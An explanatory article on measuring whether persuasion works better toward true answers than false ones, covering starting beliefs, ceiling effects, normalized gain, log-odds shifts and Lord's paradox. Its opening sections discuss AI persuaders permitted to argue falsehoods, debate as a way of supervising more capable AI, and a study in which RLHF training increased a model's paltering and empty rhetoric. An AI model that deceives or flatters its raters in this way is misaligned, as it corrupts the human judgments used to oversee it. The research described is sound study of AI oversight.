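# Controlling for starting beliefs and ceiling effects when comparing persuasion toward true and false answers

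## What a truth advantage is and why starting beliefs can imitate one

A truth advantage is the amount by which persuasion toward true answers exceeds persuasion toward false ones. Researchers look for it by asking people a question with a known answer, having someone (now often an AI system) argue for either the right answer or the wrong one, and comparing how far each kind of argument moves people. If arguments for the right answer move people further, then the procedure that changed their minds, whether a conversation, a debate or a period of reflection, tends to help them toward the truth, and the resulting beliefs deserve more trust. But true answers often start out more believable than false ones, and people report belief on a scale with fixed endpoints. These two facts can create a gap in persuasion even when both sides argue equally well.

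### Why the comparison matters

Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017) calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for the side that is right. Documentary films are symmetric. A health agency can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. If films settle the matter, the truth prevails only by luck. The essay claims asymmetry for debate under ideal conditions, which may never hold in practice. An experiment can test whether an actual conversation or debate comes close enough to those conditions to favor the side that is right, which would appear in the data as a truth advantage.

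The question has become practical because developers use human judgments to train and check AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs. Developers use these preferences to train a second model to score outputs, then use the scores to train the system. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) says the method makes strong assumptions, including that raters recognise good performance when they see it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) finds that safety classifiers, benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke a system into bad behaviour) also rely on human judgment.

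Approval alone is poor evidence of truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after this kind of training. Afterwards, more than 80 per cent of its responses earned a perfect rating, a large rise, but on one of the benchmarks empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) also became more common. The experiment shows what happens when raters reward what pleases them, but not what happens when someone argues with them, which some proposals for supervising AI depend on. In debate, the best known of these proposals, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a human or a weaker model picks the winner. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of debate as giving supervisors better training signals for systems more capable than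 themselves. A developer can train on the verdicts if they tend to favour the truth, but if they tend to favour the smoother talker, training on them will produce smoother talkers.

There are decent reasons to expect persuasion to work somewhat better toward true answers than false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that true claims tend to have more and better evidence, and that strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) add in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people defending a falsehood are more likely to contradict themselves in a way a listener can notice.

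A persuader who is indifferent to truth, however, has more arguments to choose from. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a paper on persuasion and deception by language models, suggests that arguments made only to satisfy a listener's idea of a good argument might work like sugar, a manufactured product that satisfies a craving that once served people well. A model that can persuade people both for and against the same claim may still be more persuasive when it argues for the truth. For example, it might move listeners ten points toward a falsehood and twenty toward the matching truth, a truth advantage of ten points. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that such a model's persuasive power cannot be sensitive to whether the claim is true.

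### The basic experiment

One question that Jones and colleagues used is about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. On which day is it half as big as on day 10? The answer is day 9, but people may say day 5 if they halve the number of days instead of the starter's size.

The listener, a participant in the experiment, first picks one of the two answers and rates her confidence from 0 to 100 per cent. The researchers then give a persuader one of the answers to defend, whether or not it is right. In most of their experiments the persuader was a language model whose instructions allowed it to make things up. The two exchange messages for up to five minutes, and then the listener answers again and gives a new confidence rating. With enough listeners and questions, the researchers can compare the conversations in which the persuader defended the true answer with those in which it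 defended the false one.

"True" here means only that an answer matches the answer key. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) explicitly equates lying in a debate with defending the incorrect position, whatever the debater believes.

Costello and colleagues ran a similar experiment on conspiracy theories. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated it on a slider from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The model was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and the participant then rated it again on the same slider. Because participants chose their own theories, there was no answer key. The researchers instead used conspiracy theories as a proxy for false claims, with some justification, since an automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of them as false. Arguing against a theory therefore roughly counts as arguing for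 the truth.

The slider records a credence, which is how probable a listener thinks a claim is. A choice plus a confidence rating has to be converted into a credence. Jones and colleagues treat full confidence as certainty and zero confidence as complete uncertainty, meaning the listener would switch answers half the time by chance. On that reading, a listener who picks day 5 with 40 per cent confidence has a credence of 30 per cent in day 9, which is half of the remaining 60 points. Suppose she then talks to a persuader who argues for day 9, and afterwards chooses day 9 with 20 per cent confidence. Her credence in day 9 is now 60 per cent. The table uses this invented listener to illustrate the terms that such experiments need.

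| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader | The person or AI system that argues for an assigned answer | The model that defends day 9 |
| Listener | The person or model whose belief the persuader tries to change | The participant who chats with it |
| Judge | A listener in a debate | Someone who reads a case for day 9 and a case for day 5, then decides |
| Credence | How probable a listener thinks a claim is, from 0 to 100 per cent | 50 for someone who finds both days equally likely |
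| Starting belief | The listener's credence before any persuasion | 30 per cent for day 9 |
| Prior plausibility | How believable a claim is to typical listeners before anyone argues for it | 35 per cent, if that is the average credence in day 9 among people who have heard no argument |
| Raw shift | Belief after persuasion minus belief before, in points, counted toward the persuader's side | 60 − 30 = 30 points |
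| Headroom | The distance from the starting belief to the end of the scale toward which the persuader pushes | 70 points for day 9; only 30 for a persuader who defends day 5 |
| Headroom share (also normalized gain or normalized change) | The raw shift divided by the headroom | 30 / 70, or about 0.43 |
| Log-odds shift | The change in ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the credence written as a fraction | About 1.25 |
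| Ceiling and floor effects | Distortions that arise because answers cannot go beyond the top or bottom of the scale | A listener at 98 can add only 2 points, however good the argument |
| No-persuasion control | A group that answers twice, or once, without hearing a persuader | Participants who answer the sourdough question again after a break |
| Truth advantage | The amount by which persuasion toward true answers exceeds persuasion toward false ones, on a stated score | 10 points of raw shift, if persuaders average 30 for true answers and 20 for false ones |

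The log-odds shift is the least familiar of these. Odds are the credence in a claim divided by the credence against it, so the listener in the table began at 3 to 7 and finished at 3 to 2. Her odds grew by a factor of 3.5, so her log-odds shift is the natural logarithm of 3.5, or about 1.25. A Bayesian listener, who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes, multiplies her odds by the strength of the evidence, so her log-odds shift equals the logarithm of that strength wherever she started. Real people may not behave like this, but the score at least gives us a definition of equal persuasion for an ideal reasoner.

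The control group is there because people may change their answers simply from being asked twice. Suppose that, without any persuasion, people rate a claim two points lower the second time. Persuasion against the claim will then look two points more effective than it was, and persuasion for it two points less effective. Costello and colleagues did not use such a control because earlier studies with the same set-up had found almost no change among people who talked to the AI about something unrelated.

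### Three outcomes that studies report

Studies measure persuasion in different ways. Some use the listener's final answer. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) does this with quiz takers, comparing the share of correct answers after truthful and after deceptive persuasion with the share among people who took the quiz alone. A second possible measure is the final credence, which also shows how sure the listener is, but not how sure she was at the start. A third is the change in credence, which is the main outcome for Costello and colleagues. Jones and colleagues measure both the final answer, which they call persuader success, and the change in credence.

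These outcomes can rank the same two conversations differently. For example, one listener's credence in the persuader's answer might rise from 45% to 55%, and another's from 5% to 45%. The first listener switches answers after a shift of 10 points, while the second shifts 40 points but keeps her original answer. The persuader did better with the first listener by final answer or final credence, but better with the second by change in credence. A truth advantage on one outcome therefore doesn't guarantee one on another, and a reported truth advantage means little unless readers know which outcome it refers to.

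### The rival explanation

If a study finds that persuaders succeed more often when they defend true answers, the truth may have given them better arguments, but their listeners may also have leaned toward the true answers already. In the quiz study, people who answered alone got about 70 per cent of the questions right. If persuaders changed nobody's answer, those defending true answers would still end up with about 70 per cent of their listeners agreeing with them, and those defending false answers with at most 30 per cent. Anyone who compared only those two figures would report a large truth advantage even though nobody had been persuaded. The quiz study avoids this mistake by comparing each side with the group that answered alone.

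Random assignment of sides does not remove the head start, because the true answer is just as believable whichever listeners are assigned to it. Carro and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed. This person will find it easier to believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research than that it restricted a working market, even though the second claim is true. Jones and colleagues partly checked for prior plausibility by giving some listeners only a hint, a single message that named an answer without offering reasons. If true answers were simply easier to believe, they should also be more persuasive as hints.

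Subtracting the starting belief from the final one corrects for the head start, but the limits of the scale can still distort the comparison. A listener who starts with a credence of 90 out of 100 in the true answer can rise by at most 10 points but fall by as many as 90, so raw shifts may make the false side look stronger than it is. If the listener starts at 10, as may happen with a trick question, raw shifts may instead make the true side look stronger than it is. The distortion can therefore hide a real truth advantage or imitate one.

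It is less clear how much of the head start researchers should remove. A listener who begins with the right answer may have good reasons for it, and those reasons may be what lets her see through a bad argument. Jones and colleagues suggest something like this when they remark that people with little confidence may lack the knowledge to detect a falsehood. An adjustment that treated every effect of starting belief as a nuisance could remove this useful resistance from the measurement. Still, someone deciding whether to rely on a procedure wants to know what the procedure adds. Carro and colleagues point out that unless researchers know what judges believed before a debate, the judges' accuracy afterwards may reflect the debate or only what they already knew.

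Recent studies disagree on whether a truth advantage exists. They also differ, less obviously, in their listeners' starting beliefs. Costello and colleagues included only listeners whose starting belief was strictly between 25 and 75. In two of their experiments, Jones and colleagues chose a question the listener felt unsure about for the most important conversation, and in the other two they chose one the listener felt very sure about. Carro and colleagues had about half of their judges start with the correct general belief and half with the wrong one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) grouped judges by their existing beliefs about COVID-19. These differences in starting beliefs may explain some of the disagreement about the truth advantage.

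## How equal persuasion looks unequal on a bounded scale

We can see how much starting beliefs can distort a comparison by assuming that the true and false sides are equally persuasive and calculating each score. For Bayesian listeners, equally persuasive means that each side multiplies the odds of its own answer by the same number.

### How far one argument moves a Bayesian listener

That number is the likelihood ratio, L. It is how many times more likely the listener thinks she would be to hear this argument if the claim were true than if it were false. An argument she considers equally likely either way has an L of 1 and doesn't change her belief. L reflects the weight the listener gives an argument, which may be more than it deserves, so an argument for a false claim can still have an L well above 1.

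A listener with credence p has odds of p to 1 − p. The argument turns them into odds of pL to 1 − p, and converting these back into a credence gives:

new credence = pL / (pL + 1 − p)

Subtracting the old credence p leaves the raw shift:

raw shift = p(1 − p)(L − 1) / (pL + 1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) falls to zero at both ends of the scale, so the same argument barely moves a listener who is nearly certain either way. The denominator grows with p, so the largest shift occurs below the middle of the scale. Setting the derivative to zero gives a starting belief of p = 1/(1 + √L). A listener who starts there finishes as far above 50 as she began below it. She goes from 41 to 59 when L is 2, and from 24 to 76 when L is 10. The largest shift occurs at a lower starting belief for stronger arguments because a listener who starts at 50 has at most 50 points left to gain.

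The examples that follow use an L of 2.72 because its natural logarithm is 1, so every log-odds shift is 1. An argument of this strength moves a listener 24 points if she starts at 38, but only 3 points if she starts at 95.

### Two answers to one question

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and listeners start with a credence of 70 in the true one and therefore 30 in the false one. Some listeners talk to a persuader who defends the true answer, and their credence in it rises to 86.4. The rest talk to an equally good persuader who defends the false answer, and their credence in it rises to 53.8.

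The raw shift is 16.4 points for the truth and 23.8 for the falsehood, which makes the falsehood look nearly one and a half times as persuasive. The headroom share is higher for the truth, which covered 16.4 of its 30 available points (0.55), while the falsehood covered 23.8 of 70 (0.34). Final credence is also higher for the truth, at 86 to 54. Only the log-odds shift, which is 1 for both, reflects the persuaders' equal skill.

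A study that recorded only which answer people chose would show a tie here, since both persuaders finish with their listeners above 50. If both arguments are weakened to an L of 2, the true side finishes at 82 and the false side at 46, so everyone chooses the true answer, whichever persuader they heard. The success rate would then be 100 per cent for the truth and zero for the falsehood, even though the arguments were still equally strong. The false side needs an L above 7/3, or about 2.33, to overcome its opponent's head start. In a real sample people start at different points, so success rates would change gradually instead of jumping, but the head start would still affect them. It also affects any other measure based on listeners' final beliefs, including the agent score difference that some debate researchers use.

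### Separate statements

Many experiments use separate true and false statements instead of two answers to the same question. The starting beliefs then need not add up to 100, and raw shift can err the other way. Suppose belief in a true statement starts at 50 because listeners have no idea whether it is true, and belief in a false one starts at 5 because it sounds absurd. Equally strong arguments raise belief in the true statement by 23 points and in the false one by 7.5. The raw shifts differ in favor of the true statement, but only because of the scale.

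| Claim | Starting belief | Final credence | Raw shift | Headroom share | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer to a two-answer question | 70 | 86.4 | 16.4 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| False answer to the same question | 30 | 53.8 | 23.8 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Separate true statement | 50 | 73.1 | 23.1 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Separate false statement | 5 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

For a Bayesian listener, the headroom share equals p(L − 1)/(pL + 1 − p), which rises with p for any L above 1. Between two equally good persuaders, the one whose claim started out more believable will therefore always have the larger headroom share and the higher final credence. If true claims start higher, as they usually do, both measures are biased toward finding a truth advantage.

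When two answers share 100 points, equal persuasion always produces a larger raw shift toward the one that started behind, which is usually the false one. When the statements are separate, either can gain more. A false statement gains exactly as much as the true one if it starts at 100 minus the true statement's final credence. If the true statement goes from 50 to 73, that starting point is 27. False statements that start between 27 and 50 gain more than the true one, and those that start below 27 gain less. These errors all reverse when the false claim starts out more believable, as with the sourdough question that tempts people to say day 5.

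A result that goes against the expected error is therefore more informative than one that goes with it. If the true answer to a two-answer question starts at 70 and the raw shift is still larger for the truth, the scale cannot explain the difference, at least for Bayesian listeners. If only the headroom share is larger for the truth, the scale may explain the whole difference.

Matching the average starting belief does not remove the problem, because groups with the same average can have very different spreads. If everyone in one group starts at 50, while half of another group start at 10 and half at 90, both groups average 50. With an L of 2.72, the undecided group gains 23 points on average and the divided group gains fewer than 10. If people in a study started out undecided about the true statements and divided about the false ones, the true side would look more than twice as persuasive,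 even with the same L.

### Dividing by the headroom

Physics teachers ran into ceiling effects decades ago. Education researchers give students a concept inventory, a multiple-choice test whose wrong options are common misconceptions, at the start and end of a course. In 1998 Richard Hake, who had collected results from about six thousand students, proposed dividing each class's gain by the largest gain it could have made:

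normalized gain = (average after − average before) / (100 − average before)

*Normalized gain* (McKagan, Sayre and Madsen, 2016) gives the usual description of the score, "the amount students learned divided by the amount they could have learned". Hake based his case for the score on data in which it did not correlate with how much classes knew beforehand and separated teaching methods well. Courses taught by lecture all scored below 0.3, while most courses that had students actively working on problems scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

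Hake calculated the score from class averages. Many later researchers compute it for each student and then average, and they often don't say which method they used. The two methods usually give similar results for large classes, but they may not for persuasion. In the divided group above, the average gain is 0.19 of the average headroom, but the average of the individual headroom shares is 0.38. The second figure is higher because the people who started at 90 gain only 6 points each but had only 10 left to gain.

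Individual scores also go badly wrong when someone's score falls. A student who drops from 90 to 80 gets −1, as far below zero as a perfect final score would be above it, and a student who drops from 97 to 1 gets −32. In 2007 Jeffrey Marx and Karen Cummings proposed a fix called normalized change. It divides a gain by the room above the starting score, as before, but divides a loss by the room below it:

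if the score rises: (after − before) / (100 − before)

if the score falls: (after − before) / before

Students who score zero both times, or 100 both times, drop out of the calculation. The result always lies between −1 and 1.

Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether scores of this kind depend on the starting point. In *Interpreting FCI Scores* (2005), Coletta and Phillips examined a widely used test of students' understanding of forces. At three of four universities, students who knew more beforehand had higher normalized gains. In a set of 38 classes with 2,948 students, classes that began with higher averages also had higher normalized gains.

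Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, reached a similar result with 4,551 students in 89 courses. Normalized gain correlated with the starting average at 0.43. The raw gain hardly correlated with it (0.11), so dividing by the headroom must have produced most of the relation. If two classes gain the same number of points, the one with less headroom gets the higher normalized gain. The choice of measure also affected the comparison of men and women, which covered 43 courses. Men started higher in 41 of them. Men appeared to have learned more in 33 of the 43 when learning was measured by normalized gain, but in only about half when it was measured by Cohen's d, which divides the raw gain by the spread of scores. Nissen and colleagues conclude that normalized gain overcorrects for ceiling effects, because it is based on the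 assumption that people who start high will find it harder to improve, whereas in education people who have done well before tend to do well again.

*Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics* (Von Korff, Archibeque and colleagues, 2016), however, found no correlation between a class's starting average and its normalized gain after correcting for the test and the teaching method. Marx and Cummings found a bias in favour of students who started with low scores. Papers that defend normalized gain include *Why normalized gain should continue to be used* (Coletta and Steinert, 2020) and *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used* (Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues, 2024), which treat it as a way to estimate learning rates.

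A correlation between the score and the starting point can't settle the dispute, because it has two possible causes. The score may exaggerate the progress of people with little headroom, or people who start high may really learn more. Likewise in persuasion, if true answers start higher and also show a larger headroom share, dividing by headroom may be the cause, or listeners who lean toward the truth may be better at recognising good arguments for it. The headroom share is the right score for listeners who have a learning rate in the defenders' sense. Such listeners close a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, say 40 per cent, wherever they start, but a Bayesian listener doesn't close a fixed fraction.

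### Headroom share in tests of language models

*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula, normalized change, to conversations between language models. One model argues for a claim while another plays the listener and rates its agreement from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). The score counts a rise as a share of the distance from the starting rating to 5, and a fall as a share of the distance to 1. The researchers chose it because listeners who start out opposed have more room to rise, which would inflate a score based on points alone. They also argue that point changes are inconsistent across listeners and kinds of claim.

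The division gives every conversation the same maximum score, but it does not give equally strong arguments the same score. A listener that moves from 4 to 5 scores 1, the maximum, while one that moves from 1 to 2 scores 0.25. Arguments for claims that listeners find absurd will therefore tend to look weaker than they are. In the paper, GPT-4o was over 50 per cent more resistant to misinformation than Llama-3.3-70B, but part of that gap could come from where each model's ratings began. Comparisons between persuaders are safer, because each listener model kept the same opening statement and rating for a given claim, whichever persuader it faced. The experiment can't show whether true answers are easier to argue for than false ones, because the persuader defended a wrong answer on all 817 factual questions.

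Normalized change has another flaw: it can show a truth advantage even when nobody is persuaded. Suppose a listener whose real opinion is 4 is equally likely to answer 3 or 5 when asked again. The rise scores 1 and the fall scores −0.33, so the average is +0.33. For a listener at 2, the same variation averages −0.33. If true claims started at 4 and false ones at 2, random variation alone would produce a truth advantage of 0.67, a third of the range of possible scores. Hake's original formula avoids this because it divides rises and falls by the same number.

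Such variation is common. McKagan and colleagues report that students' scores often fall between tests, perhaps only because they guessed luckily the first time and unluckily the second. When Bozdag and colleagues asked their listener models for the same rating five more times, most gave fairly steady answers, but Llama-3.1-8B's average across the repeats differed from its original rating by more than a full point. A model like that could look easy or hard to persuade depending mainly on where its ratings started.

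### Log-odds, and what listeners really do

The log-odds shift gave the right answer in every example so far, but those examples assumed a Bayesian listener, whose log-odds move by the same amount for the same evidence, whatever the starting belief. In practice, the measure also fails at the ends of the scale, because log-odds are infinite at a credence of 100 and minus infinity at zero. People do report full confidence, and the conversion that Jones and colleagues used gives them a credence of exactly 0 or 100.

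Researchers using log-odds must replace answers of 0 or 100 with slightly less extreme values, and their choice of replacement can change the result. Suppose a persuader arguing for the true answer moves one listener from 90 to 100. Recording the 100 as 99 gives a log-odds shift of 2.4, while recording it as 99.9 gives a shift of 4.7. If nine other listeners each shift by 1, the average for all ten is 1.14 in the first case and 1.37 in the second. Compared with an average shift of exactly 1 toward the false answer, the truth advantage is 0.14 or 0.37, depending only on how the analyst recorded one answer.

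The bias can favor either side. True answers that start high are more likely to reach 100, which inflates measured persuasion toward the truth. But false statements are more likely to start at 0, and a listener who moves from 0 to 5 also registers a very large shift, which inflates the false side. Log-odds are very sensitive near the ends of the scale even when no one answers exactly 0 or 100. A move from 98 to 99 counts as much as a move from 50 to 67, although a one-point move on a slider may be accidental.

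The assumption about listeners is harder to deal with, because each score is correct for a different kind of listener. A Bayesian multiplies her odds. Another listener might close a fixed fraction of the gap between her view and the persuader's. A third might move up a set number of points after any decent argument. The table uses the earlier question, where the true answer starts at 70 and the false one at 30. Each row assumes that both persuaders are equally good by that listener's rule.

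| How the listener responds | True side | False side | Raw shift (true, false) | Headroom share (true, false) | Log-odds shift (true, false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies her odds by 2.72 | 70 to 86 | 30 to 54 | 16, 24 | 0.55, 0.34 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Closes 40 per cent of the gap | 70 to 82 | 30 to 58 | 12, 28 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.67, 1.17 |
| Moves up 15 points | 70 to 85 | 30 to 45 | 15, 15 | 0.50, 0.21 | 0.89, 0.65 |

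The log-odds shift shows a spurious advantage for falsehood if people close a fixed fraction of the gap, and a spurious advantage for truth if they move by a fixed number of points. Switching from raw shifts to log-odds therefore helps only to the extent that people behave more like the listener in the top row than like the others.

Data can help decide between these rules. A researcher can take only the conversations on one side, sort listeners by starting belief, and see which score stays level across the groups. If people are roughly Bayesian, the log-odds shift should stay level while the raw shift peaks a little below the middle. This test is better than choosing a score by habit, but it isn't clean. People with different starting beliefs may also differ in what they know, and extreme first answers tend to be followed by milder ones even without persuasion (regression to the mean).

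Another reason to use raw shift, which doesn't depend on how minds work, is that people act on their credence. A patient who now gives a useless treatment a 54 per cent chance of working may take it, and one who gives it 12.5 per cent probably won't, even if equally strong arguments moved them both. Raw shift may therefore be the right measure of a conversation's harm or benefit, but it is a poor guide to whether the arguments for the true answer were better.

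### Differences that survive any rescaling

Memory researchers faced a similar choice in the 1970s. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that the probability of a correct response matters only as a measure of something underlying it, such as the strength of a memory. Researchers therefore have to specify how the probability relates to that underlying quantity before they can conclude much. Loftus was writing about interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. A truth advantage is an interaction because the effect of persuasion depends on whether the persuader defends the true or the false answer.

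Some interactions are removable, meaning that they vanish under a monotone rescaling, which keeps every answer in the same order but may stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. Converting credences to log-odds is one such rescaling. It removes the 7-point advantage for falsehood in the 70 and 30 case and the 16-point advantage for truth in the case of the separate statements. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) explains that a removable interaction is ambiguous, because two effects that add up in the underlying quantity can produce it if the measure is a curved function of that quantity. Rescaling can also create an interaction where there was none, as *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* points out about memory tests. The listener who always moves 15 points, for example, has equal raw shifts but unequal log-odds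 shifts.

The choice of scale doesn't change the winner in a crossover, where the side that starts behind finishes ahead. Suppose listeners who hear the case for the truth go from 40 to 80, while those who hear the case for the falsehood go from 50 to 70. The true side's path covers all of the false side's path and some more at each end, so the true side has the larger shift on the raw scale, in log-odds and on any other order-preserving scale. In the 70 and 30 example, the paths run from 70 to 86 and from 30 to 54 and don't overlap, so an analyst could make either side win by choosing which part of the scale to stretch.

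Crossovers may be rare where true answers tend to start higher, because a crossover requires the true side to start lower and end higher. Equal starting points work nearly as well. If both sides start at 50 and the true side reaches 80 while the false side reaches 65, the true side covers the false side's whole range and continues past it, as it does in a crossover. The difference would disappear only on a scale that failed to distinguish beliefs above 65, which would be an ordinary ceiling effect.

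This guarantee holds for individual listeners but not always for averages. Suppose two people hear each side and all four start at 50. Both people who hear the truth finish at 80, while the two who hear the falsehood finish at 60 and 99. The average raw shift is 30 points for the truth and 29.5 for the falsehood, but the average log-odds shift is 1.4 for the truth and 2.5 for the falsehood. The true side's lead is safe from rescaling only if, at every point on the scale, at least as many of its listeners finish above that point as on the false side. Researchers can check this by plotting the final answers, but readers can't check it from the two averages alone.

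### How far existing evaluations agree

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) partly shows how much such choices matter in practice. The study adapted nine published tests of how persuasive a language model is to a common set-up and ran them on the same fifteen models. One was the test from *Persuade Me if You Can*, with its headroom share. Others measured how often a listener model adopted a false answer, how much money it gave to a model playing a con artist, or how often a judge preferred a model's argument to a reference text.

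The resulting rankings had little in common. Seven different models came first on at least one test. Across the eight tests that gave repeatable results, the average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Random noise explains little of the disagreement, since correcting for it raised the average only to 0.29. The correlation was 0.35 among the ten smaller models that the researchers ran themselves and zero among the five most advanced.

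Dementaviciute and colleagues then asked whether the way a test scores persuasion explains the disagreement. Four of the eight tests measured a change from a baseline or a comparison with a reference, and the other four measured an outcome on its own, such as dollars donated. Tests with the same kind of score agreed somewhat better (0.36) than tests with different kinds (0.17), but the difference was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for having tried eighteen groupings. It also fell from 0.19 to 0.01 when they left out attempts in which a model had refused the task or returned nothing. The kind of task seemed to matter more. Tests of honest argument agreed fairly well, while tests of manipulation hardly agreed with any other test.

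This comparison does not show that the choice of score is harmless, because the tests differed in task, topic and listener as well as in scoring. To learn how often raw shift, headroom share and log-odds shift disagree about the same conversations, someone would have to compute all three from one set of before-and-after credences.

However, the study identifies a source of error that no choice of score can correct. When asked to argue for false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but in 64 per cent of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead of supporting it. When it did argue for the falsehood, it succeeded 91 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for the typical model. In the question where equally strong arguments move listeners 16 points toward the truth and 24 toward the falsehood, suppose the persuader abandons the false side in 64 per cent of its conversations and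 belief doesn't change in those. The false side's average would fall from 24 points to under 9. The truth would come out ahead on raw shift, headroom share and log-odds because the persuader had mostly stopped arguing for the falsehood.

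## Noisy ratings, answers piled at the ends, and adjustment for the starting belief

The calculations so far mostly treated a rating as an exact record of what a listener believes, but real ratings vary. Someone who gives day 9 a credence of 90 may give it 80 an hour later without having thought about sourdough in between. This noise averages out in a large sample unless researchers choose listeners by their first rating or adjust for that rating. Persuasion studies often do one or the other.

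### Drift without persuasion

Suppose the average credence in the true answer is 60 and retest reliability is 0.7. Retest reliability is the correlation between two ratings that the same people give with no persuasion in between. If both sets of ratings are equally spread out, a reliability of 0.7 means that people's second ratings are, on average, 70 per cent as far from 60 as their first:

expected second rating = 60 + 0.7 × (first rating − 60)

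Listeners who first say 10 will average 25 the second time, and those who first say 90 will average 81. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Some of the people who said 10 meant it, but others have a higher credence and happened to answer low, and will probably answer higher the next time.

Researchers who want a hard test might give every persuader listeners who reject the assigned answer. Persuaders for the truth would get listeners with a credence of 10 in the true answer. Persuaders for the falsehood would get listeners at 90, whose credence in the false answer is therefore also 10. The starting beliefs match, but even if the persuaders have no effect, the first group would move 15 points toward the assigned answer and the second only 9, producing a truth advantage of 6 points. This happens because the true answer is more popular, so listeners who firmly reject it start further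 from the average than those who firmly accept it, and drift further back toward it.

Assigning sides at random doesn't remove the gap. If half the listeners start at 10 and half at 90, their average credence in the truth rises from 50 to 53 whichever side they hear. That counts as a 3-point gain for the true side and a 3-point loss for the false side, so the gap is again 6 points. The drift would vanish if the study included all listeners, because their average credence is 60 at both ratings.

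A no-persuasion control removes the spurious advantage. Suppose real persuaders take the first group from 10 to 45 and the second from 90 to 61, for raw shifts of 35 and 29. Control listeners with the same first ratings drift by 15 and 9. Subtracting the drift leaves 20 points of persuasion on each side. However, the researchers have to select the control group in the same way, because unselected people would show no average drift, and subtracting zero would leave the 6-point difference. A control group borrowed from an earlier study would have the same problem.

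Researchers can also ask for two ratings before the persuader begins, using the first to select listeners and the second as the baseline for measuring the shift. Listeners who first said 10 will average 25 on the second rating and, without persuasion, 25 on the third, so the drift is over before the conversation starts. This works only if the errors in the ratings are independent, which they may not be, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it.

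### Change scores and Lord's paradox

Researchers who adjust for the starting belief usually choose between two analyses. One compares change scores, meaning the average raw shift on each side. The other is analysis of covariance, a regression of the final credence on the side and the starting belief. With all beliefs counted toward the persuader's answer, both fit one formula:

truth advantage = (true side's final average − false side's) − c × (true side's starting average − false side's)

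Using change scores sets c to 1, and comparing only final beliefs sets it to 0. Analysis of covariance estimates c from the data as the number of points final belief rises for each extra point of starting belief among listeners on the same side.

In most randomised experiments the choice of c matters little, because the groups start out equal on average. It does matter when measuring a truth advantage, because random assignment doesn't remove the difference in starting beliefs between the true and false sides. One side might start at 70, for example, and the other at 30.

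*An Empirical Unravelling of Lord's Paradox* traces the resulting puzzle to Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service.

That 2017 paper recounts Lord's hypothetical example from 1967, in which a dietician weighs male and female students at the start and end of a year of dining-hall food. One statistician compares the changes in weight and finds no difference between the sexes. Another uses analysis of covariance and concludes that men gained much more than women who started at a similar weight.

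The same thing can happen with persuasion. Suppose nobody is persuaded, the sides start at average ratings of 70 and 30, and reliability within each side is 0.7. Both averages stay the same, so change scores correctly show no truth advantage. Analysis of covariance estimates c at 0.7 and subtracts only 0.7 × 40 from the final 40-point gap between the sides, which leaves a truth advantage of 12 points.

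Both figures are accurate, but they measure different things. Change scores show whether the average listener moved further on one answer than on the other. Analysis of covariance compares listeners who gave the same first rating. Someone who first rates the true answer 50 is below that answer's average and will tend to rise to 56, while someone who first rates the false answer 50 is above its average and will tend to fall to 44. This 12-point difference is real, but persuasion did not cause it. A control group would show the same difference, and subtracting it would make the two analyses agree.

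Statisticians have long disagreed about whether to compare change scores or use analysis of covariance. *Lord's 'paradox' explained* (2023) quotes Lord's later view that analysis of covariance would not give a good answer to his question, and a 2001 paper by London and Wright that usually prefers it. *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data* (2019) criticises both. It argues that change scores generally have no meaningful causal interpretation in observational data, and that adjusting for starting weight removes any effect that sex has on final weight through starting weight. Persuasion studies often aim to remove the equivalent path through starting belief, because a head start isn't a result of persuasion. That favours analysis of covariance, but only if the ratings measure starting beliefs well and the adjustment correctly models how final beliefs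 depend on them.

Regressing the change in belief, rather than the final belief, on side and starting belief doesn't avoid the choice because, as the 2019 paper points out, it is equivalent to analysis of covariance.

### What a noisy starting belief leaves behind

Ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools rise together because hot days increase both, so controlling for temperature should remove the link. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated 120 days and controlled for a rating of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40. The correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.33 and stayed statistically significant. Controlling for the recorded temperature instead brought it to −0.02. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, a significant false link remained after controlling for the rating 92 per cent of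 the time.

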